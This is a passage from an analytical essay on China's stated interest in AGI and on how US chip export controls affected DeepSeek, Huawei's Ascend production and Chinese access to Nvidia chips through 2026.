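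Jamestown's best point is that adoption and frontier research can support each other. Widespread use brings in revenue and political support, which help fund research, so Loke's evidence for adoption does not rule out an interest in AGI. The local programs are also real evidence of that interest, but the case is weaker for the national leadership. The article concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018, and it counts official support for large models and AI agents as support for AGI, a standard that almost any government promoting modern AI would meet.

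The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which also makes leaders' statements harder to interpret. The Politburo used the term in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the party newspaper *People's Daily* later explained it as AI that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialized AI. The industry ministry then included it in a funding round for projects that planned data centers with just 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The Skeptic wins the debate in the article. If the Politburo did mean AGI in 2023, the term's absence from the 2025 summary is even more striking.

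The term returned in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets China's policy direction until 2030. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, translates the plan's wording as "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Johanna Costigan, in the 2026 DigiChina forum, prefers the translation "general-purpose AI". Qian has the better argument, because the plan's next sentence discusses general-purpose large models separately, which would be odd if the two terms meant the same thing.

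AGI is now a stated national interest, which Toner's reading of the 2025 summary gave no reason to expect. It is still a small one, because "explore" commits nobody to a date or a budget, and Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report does not mention AGI. The same plan has a separate section on AI+ and mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, by Martin Chorzempa's count in the forum. The top leadership's emphasis had not changed by the summer either, as the headline of a Jiemian News report on the Politburo's July 30, 2026 meeting was again about AI+ and an "intelligent economy".

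Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI is close and decisive. Qian thinks the pressure to pursue AGI comes from scientists who present their research in the language of official programs such as AI+. Many of them expect general intelligence to come from machines that learn in the physical world. One is Zheng Nanning, the speaker whom Toner took as a sign of the Politburo's indifference. His background in computer vision suits the embodied approach that CSET found in Wuhan, though it looks old-fashioned next to work on chatbots. The leaders may therefore have heard about a form of AGI that American readers would not recognize, although the published summary is not enough to confirm this.

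Chinese organizations may also pursue work linked to AGI without using the American terms for it. Qian reports that the Chinese company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, and that a system at a state-backed Shanghai lab discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In Qian's view, both were attempting recursive self-improvement, the American labs' term for AI improving itself without human help, which those labs regard as a main route to AGI. The Shanghai lab called its system a "self-evolving closed loop", but neither organization used the American term or its Chinese equivalent.

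Beijing would find it harder to disguise how it allocates money and chips. ChinaTalk's debate suggests watching for a sudden concentration of resources, which its author had not seen in early 2025. The 2026 plan offers mixed evidence. Triolo notes in the later forum that the plan considers building "ultra-large" computing clusters, which a serious push for AGI would need. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says she thinks the plan's main purpose is to get more out of the hardware China already has, by pooling computing power nationally and stopping local officials from building wasteful data centers.

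## Evidence from chips: how far export controls held Chinese labs back

China's supply of compute limits what its leaders can achieve with AI. In 2025 the analysts disagreed about how tight that limit was.

### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek reported in its V3 paper that training the model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. According to Winter-Levy, DeepSeek used only about 2,000 chips, so the run would have lasted roughly two months. As Allen told the House subcommittee, the $5.576 million covers only the final, successful run. It leaves out the hundreds of earlier experiments, the later fine-tuning, and the cost of serving users. DeepSeek said in the paper what the figure excluded, but many people repeated the figure without mentioning the exclusions.

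SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times as much. Allen's CSIS report gives the consultancy's breakdown: at least 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 of the older A100s. The smaller sum is roughly the cost of renting machines for a single job, while the larger is the purchase price of a whole fleet that the company could use again for later models. Neither is the full cost of developing R1. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, but if its estimate is even roughly right, DeepSeek was a rich and well-equipped lab.

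Nvidia could never lawfully sell the H100s in that list to China, so DeepSeek had a reason to hide any it owned. The industry analyst Ben Thompson found good evidence for the company's account in the design of its models, since many of its techniques are ideal for chips that exchange data slowly, as H800s do. This suggests DeepSeek used a lot of H800s, though it may have used other chips too.

### How the H800 met the 2022 limits

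The October 2022 rule set two thresholds, one for a chip's processing power and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia could legally sell China a chip that exceeded one threshold but not the other. American officials foresaw this but assumed that Nvidia would need several years to develop such a chip, and that Chinese customers would have to use the V100, a model from 2017, until then.

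They did not realize that Nvidia could modify chips it had already made. Its chips contain tiny electrical fuses, which let the company switch off a defective part and still sell the rest. Nvidia blew fuses on the A100 to slow its connections without reducing its processing power, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100, needed only minor re-engineering.

Former officials told Allen that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in those twelve months exceeded $9 billion, although that includes some chips with little use in AI. Chinese buyers had almost no reason to smuggle anything better. Allen concludes that DeepSeek's success reflects "in large part" the delayed effects of a badly designed first rule. RAND's analysts agree, and they estimate that an effective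 rule would have forced DeepSeek to train V3 on H20s. The H100 has 6.7 times the computing performance of the H20.

It is less clear how much the H800's slower connections held DeepSeek back. The RAND commentary treats the chip as equal to the H100. Liang said that American restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same result, and Allen takes this to refer to the H800. DeepSeek's engineers evidently thought the problem was worth working around, since they wrote some of their instructions in PTX, a lower-level language than Nvidia's standard CUDA software, to control exactly how each chip handled its work. Allen calls this extremely difficult and says few developers had tried it.

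Analysts drew very different lessons from the loophole, sometimes within the same institution. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025) describes a House hearing in May at which Toner said the controls had been "a huge success", or at least showed signs of becoming one. Toner argued, much as Allen did, that DeepSeek had bought its chips during the gap in 2023 and could no longer buy more like them. At the same hearing Benjamin Jensen, Allen's colleague at CSIS, called the controls "futile", because China kept advancing through loopholes and third countries. Singer and Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment paper judged the impact of the 2022 controls "modest", citing Chinese stockpiles and Nvidia's adapted chips.

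Allen and Toner treated the H800 as a mistake that Washington had corrected, while Jensen saw such gaps as a lasting feature of the policy. Jensen's view looked stronger a year later, when Chinese companies were lawfully renting advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

In the January interview, Sheehan said DeepSeek's efficiency was likely "a knock-on effect" of the controls, because Chinese companies had to be creative with limited compute. In the passage CSET quotes, Bansemer and Miller point to better memory management and synthetic data, which is training material that AI models generate. Corrigan told GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?* that American policy had "created a need" for a more efficient approach. In the *Newsweek* op-ed, Corrigan and Bresnick wrote that Washington could restrict hardware but could not control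 "the inventiveness of Chinese AI developers", according to CSET.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) makes the boldest version of the argument. It argues that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers with limited chips are under more pressure to use them well. It adds that once China can make its own advanced chips, the country will have both the hardware and the efficient methods.

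Allen replies that every leading lab was already pursuing efficiency. The research group Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms and model designs were improving AI about threefold a year, not counting gains from more computing power. DeepSeek's parent company had worked obsessively on computing efficiency before the controls existed, because high-frequency traders compete over billionths of a second. RAND's analysts add that if scarcity produced better research, poorly equipped startups would lead the field, but the leaders are companies that have invested heavily in AI chips.

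These points are strong evidence against the Brookings argument. They are much weaker evidence against Bansemer and Miller, who claim only that scarcity prompted some of DeepSeek's innovations. Allen concedes that claim, writing that Chinese labs chose efficiency research suited to the H800 because it was the most attractive path open to them. The controls probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on but had little effect on the general pace of improvement.

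Allen also argues that critics should compare China's progress with how far it would have gone without the controls, rather than comparing Chinese labs before and after them. Before 2022, Chinese companies already produced more AI patents than American ones and spent nearly as much on data centers. Allen thinks it "entirely possible" that China would now be ahead without the controls. In December 2025, Allen told senators that the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been in China had there been no controls.

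This is the right comparison, but nobody can observe the China that Allen describes. In the same testimony, Allen warned against confident claims about what would have happened under a different policy, and that warning also applies to Allen's own claim about a million-chip cluster. China came to dominate solar cells and became highly competitive in electric cars without American export controls on either, so the presence or absence of controls does not by itself explain Chinese progress.

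Allen also argues that chips denied to China went mostly to American companies. Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made for it, so each one sold to a Chinese customer meant one fewer for somebody else. This holds while chips are scarce, but the benefit was smaller than this suggests because Nvidia never stopped making chips for China. It reportedly shipped a million H20s there in 2024, which also took up manufacturing capacity.

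### One good model, or service for a whole country

In Sheehan and Winter-Levy's interview, Winter-Levy drew a distinction that could resolve much of this dispute, between two theories of what the controls can do. The most optimistic theory is that they could stop China from training any highly capable frontier model, but R1 cast serious doubt on that. The more realistic theory is that they can slow China's effort to spread powerful AI through its economy and military. R1 did not undermine this theory, because serving billions of people takes far more compute than building one impressive model.

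DeepSeek's difficulties seemed to support Winter-Levy's view. When users rushed to its app in early 2025, the service had widespread outages and the company temporarily stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks. Allen thought it far more likely that the company lacked computing capacity, which is plausible but remains an inference.

Chinese executives have said that chips are their main problem. In July 2024 Liang told an interviewer that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." The shortage did not prevent DeepSeek from releasing R1 half a year later. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice president in Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources the "most severe problem" and expected tighter controls to widen the gap with the United States in adopting AI.

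Wang's complaint is about adoption, which Beijing had put first. The shortage also gives Huawei an opportunity. Allen reports that DeepSeek tested the Ascend 910C and found that it was unattractive for training but delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance in inference.

### How many chips could Huawei make?

Allen starts his estimate of Huawei's potential output with SMIC's production of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. SMIC aimed to process 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 on its 7-nanometer line, its most advanced in regular production.

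| Step | Calculation | Monthly result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 910B dies | 50,000 wafers × 80 dies | 4,000,000 |
| Fully working dies | 20 percent yield | 800,000 |
| 910C chips before packaging | Two dies per chip | 400,000 |
| 910C chips after packaging | 75 percent survive | 300,000 |

Allen stops at 400,000 and notes that packaging, the step that joins the dies and memory into one unit, would reduce the number further. The last row applies the survival rate for packaging that Allen gives elsewhere in the report. The result is 3.6 million chips a year, an upper bound for that yield because it assumes that SMIC makes only Ascends, which Allen considers unlikely. Huawei needs the same production line for its phones, laptops and telecommunications equipment, SMIC has other customers, and Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory was uncertain.

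The 50,000 wafers were also a target. SMIC was producing about 20,000 a month when Allen wrote, enough for 120,000 finished chips on the same assumptions. SMIC planned to expand with American-made tools acquired from other Chinese companies, two of which had told their suppliers they would use the equipment only for less advanced chips.

The number of dies per wafer can be calculated from geometry, but the wafer target, the yield and the packaging losses all come from unnamed sources. The yield is particularly uncertain. In February 2025 the *Financial Times*, also citing anonymous people, put it at about 40 percent, which would double every later figure in the table. Allen's sources insisted on 20 percent, and he suggests that the newspaper's sources may have included chips that worked at reduced performance.

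The US government's public estimate was far lower. On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget*, 2025) that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* presents the number as a maximum. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but he also warned lawmakers against "a false sense of security", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

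A single month at Allen's upper bound would exceed Kessler's total for the year. The estimates differ partly because Allen calculated what SMIC could make at full capacity at the end of 2025, whereas Kessler forecast Huawei's actual output. That does not explain the whole gap. At Allen's figure of six finished chips per wafer, Huawei would need only about 33,000 wafers to make 200,000 chips, and SMIC was already processing that many wafers in less than two months. Either Ascends received a small share of SMIC's production, or something else, such as memory, limited Huawei's output, or Allen's sources were too optimistic.

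Huawei also had chips that SMIC did not make. Officials told Allen that TSMC had manufactured more than 2 million 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies, in violation of the controls, enough for about 750,000 910Cs after packaging losses. In a letter from its chairman, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) put the number of dies at nearly 3 million. It also cited an analysis by the firm TechInsights, which found that the 910C's critical components came from TSMC and two South Korean memory makers. The committee was arguing against selling China better chips, so it had reason to play down Chinese manufacturing. But the components are physical evidence, and they suggest that the 910C in 2025 was a poor guide to what China could produce alone.

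### Huawei's output and DeepSeek's hardware in 2026

Allen expected China to have "millions" of Ascend chips within a year or two. The estimates for 2026 vary almost as widely as those for 2025. The committee's letter quotes a press report that White House officials expected Huawei to have the capacity to make "a few million" 910C chips in 2026 when they decided to allow H200 sales. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited a much lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That estimate puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States.

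Feith also says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, the institute's range corresponds to between 300,000 and 1.3 million Huawei chips. Allen's forecast therefore looks high for domestic production alone, though including the dies from TSMC narrows the gap. Allen was more clearly right about quality. According to the 2026 report of the House Select Committee on the CCP, China still cannot make 5-nanometer chips at scale, and Feith says Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

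Individual data centers show a similar gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Two sites are too few to measure the gap between the countries, but the comparison is consistent with the institute's estimate that Huawei's output is tiny compared with America's.

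Singer and Sheehan suggested in July 2025 that a lack of high-end chips might be delaying R2, the expected successor to R1. Research can also be delayed for reasons unrelated to hardware, so the chips DeepSeek used afterward are better evidence. In December 2025 *The Information* reported that the company was using banned Nvidia chips to develop a model, which the committee's letter cites as proof of how badly DeepSeek needed them. A year later DeepSeek was running a newer model, V4.1 Flash, partly on Huawei hardware. It said that Ascend 950 chips handled substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

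That matches the division Allen described, with Nvidia chips for training and Huawei's for inference. It came sooner than DeepSeek had expected, if Allen's sources were right that the company thought Huawei's chips and software were years from being a viable alternative. The division may not last, since Chinese labs have already trained some models on domestic chips, according to Graylin's spring 2026 essay for the Asia Society, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

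### American chips, sold and rented

The H200 decision has so far changed less than either side expected. In January 2026 BIS began to review license applications case by case. Applicants must show, among other things, that the sales will not reduce supply for American customers. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies. In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" chips had been shipped, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

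Graylin points out that the Chinese government also slowed its own labs by making companies get its approval before buying H200s. But Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the House committee's report cites estimates that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese companies. Wei Shaojun, a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better." Beijing is pursuing self-reliance gradually, accepting American chips where its companies need them but wanting to decide how many they buy.

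Chinese companies had meanwhile turned to renting chips abroad. The House committee's report cites press accounts that Alibaba trained its latest models in Southeast Asian data centers, and that ByteDance arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. The B200 is more advanced than any chip Nvidia may sell to China. The November 2026 rule on such rentals is too recent to have affected the Chinese models now in use, so the quality of those models does not prove that Chinese labs can manage with Chinese chips.

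Those models are close to the American frontier. Graylin puts the gap at two or three months in spring 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. He is a critic of the controls, and he supports his case partly with rankings of the most-used models, which reflect low prices as well as ability. But even twice that gap would be well under a year. Allen wrote in March 2025 that it was unrealistic to expect an American lead of "more than a year or two", even with extremely aggressive controls. He meant this as a ceiling, so a lead of a few months does not contradict it, but it does suggest that the controls, as Washington enforced them, gave American labs much less time than that.
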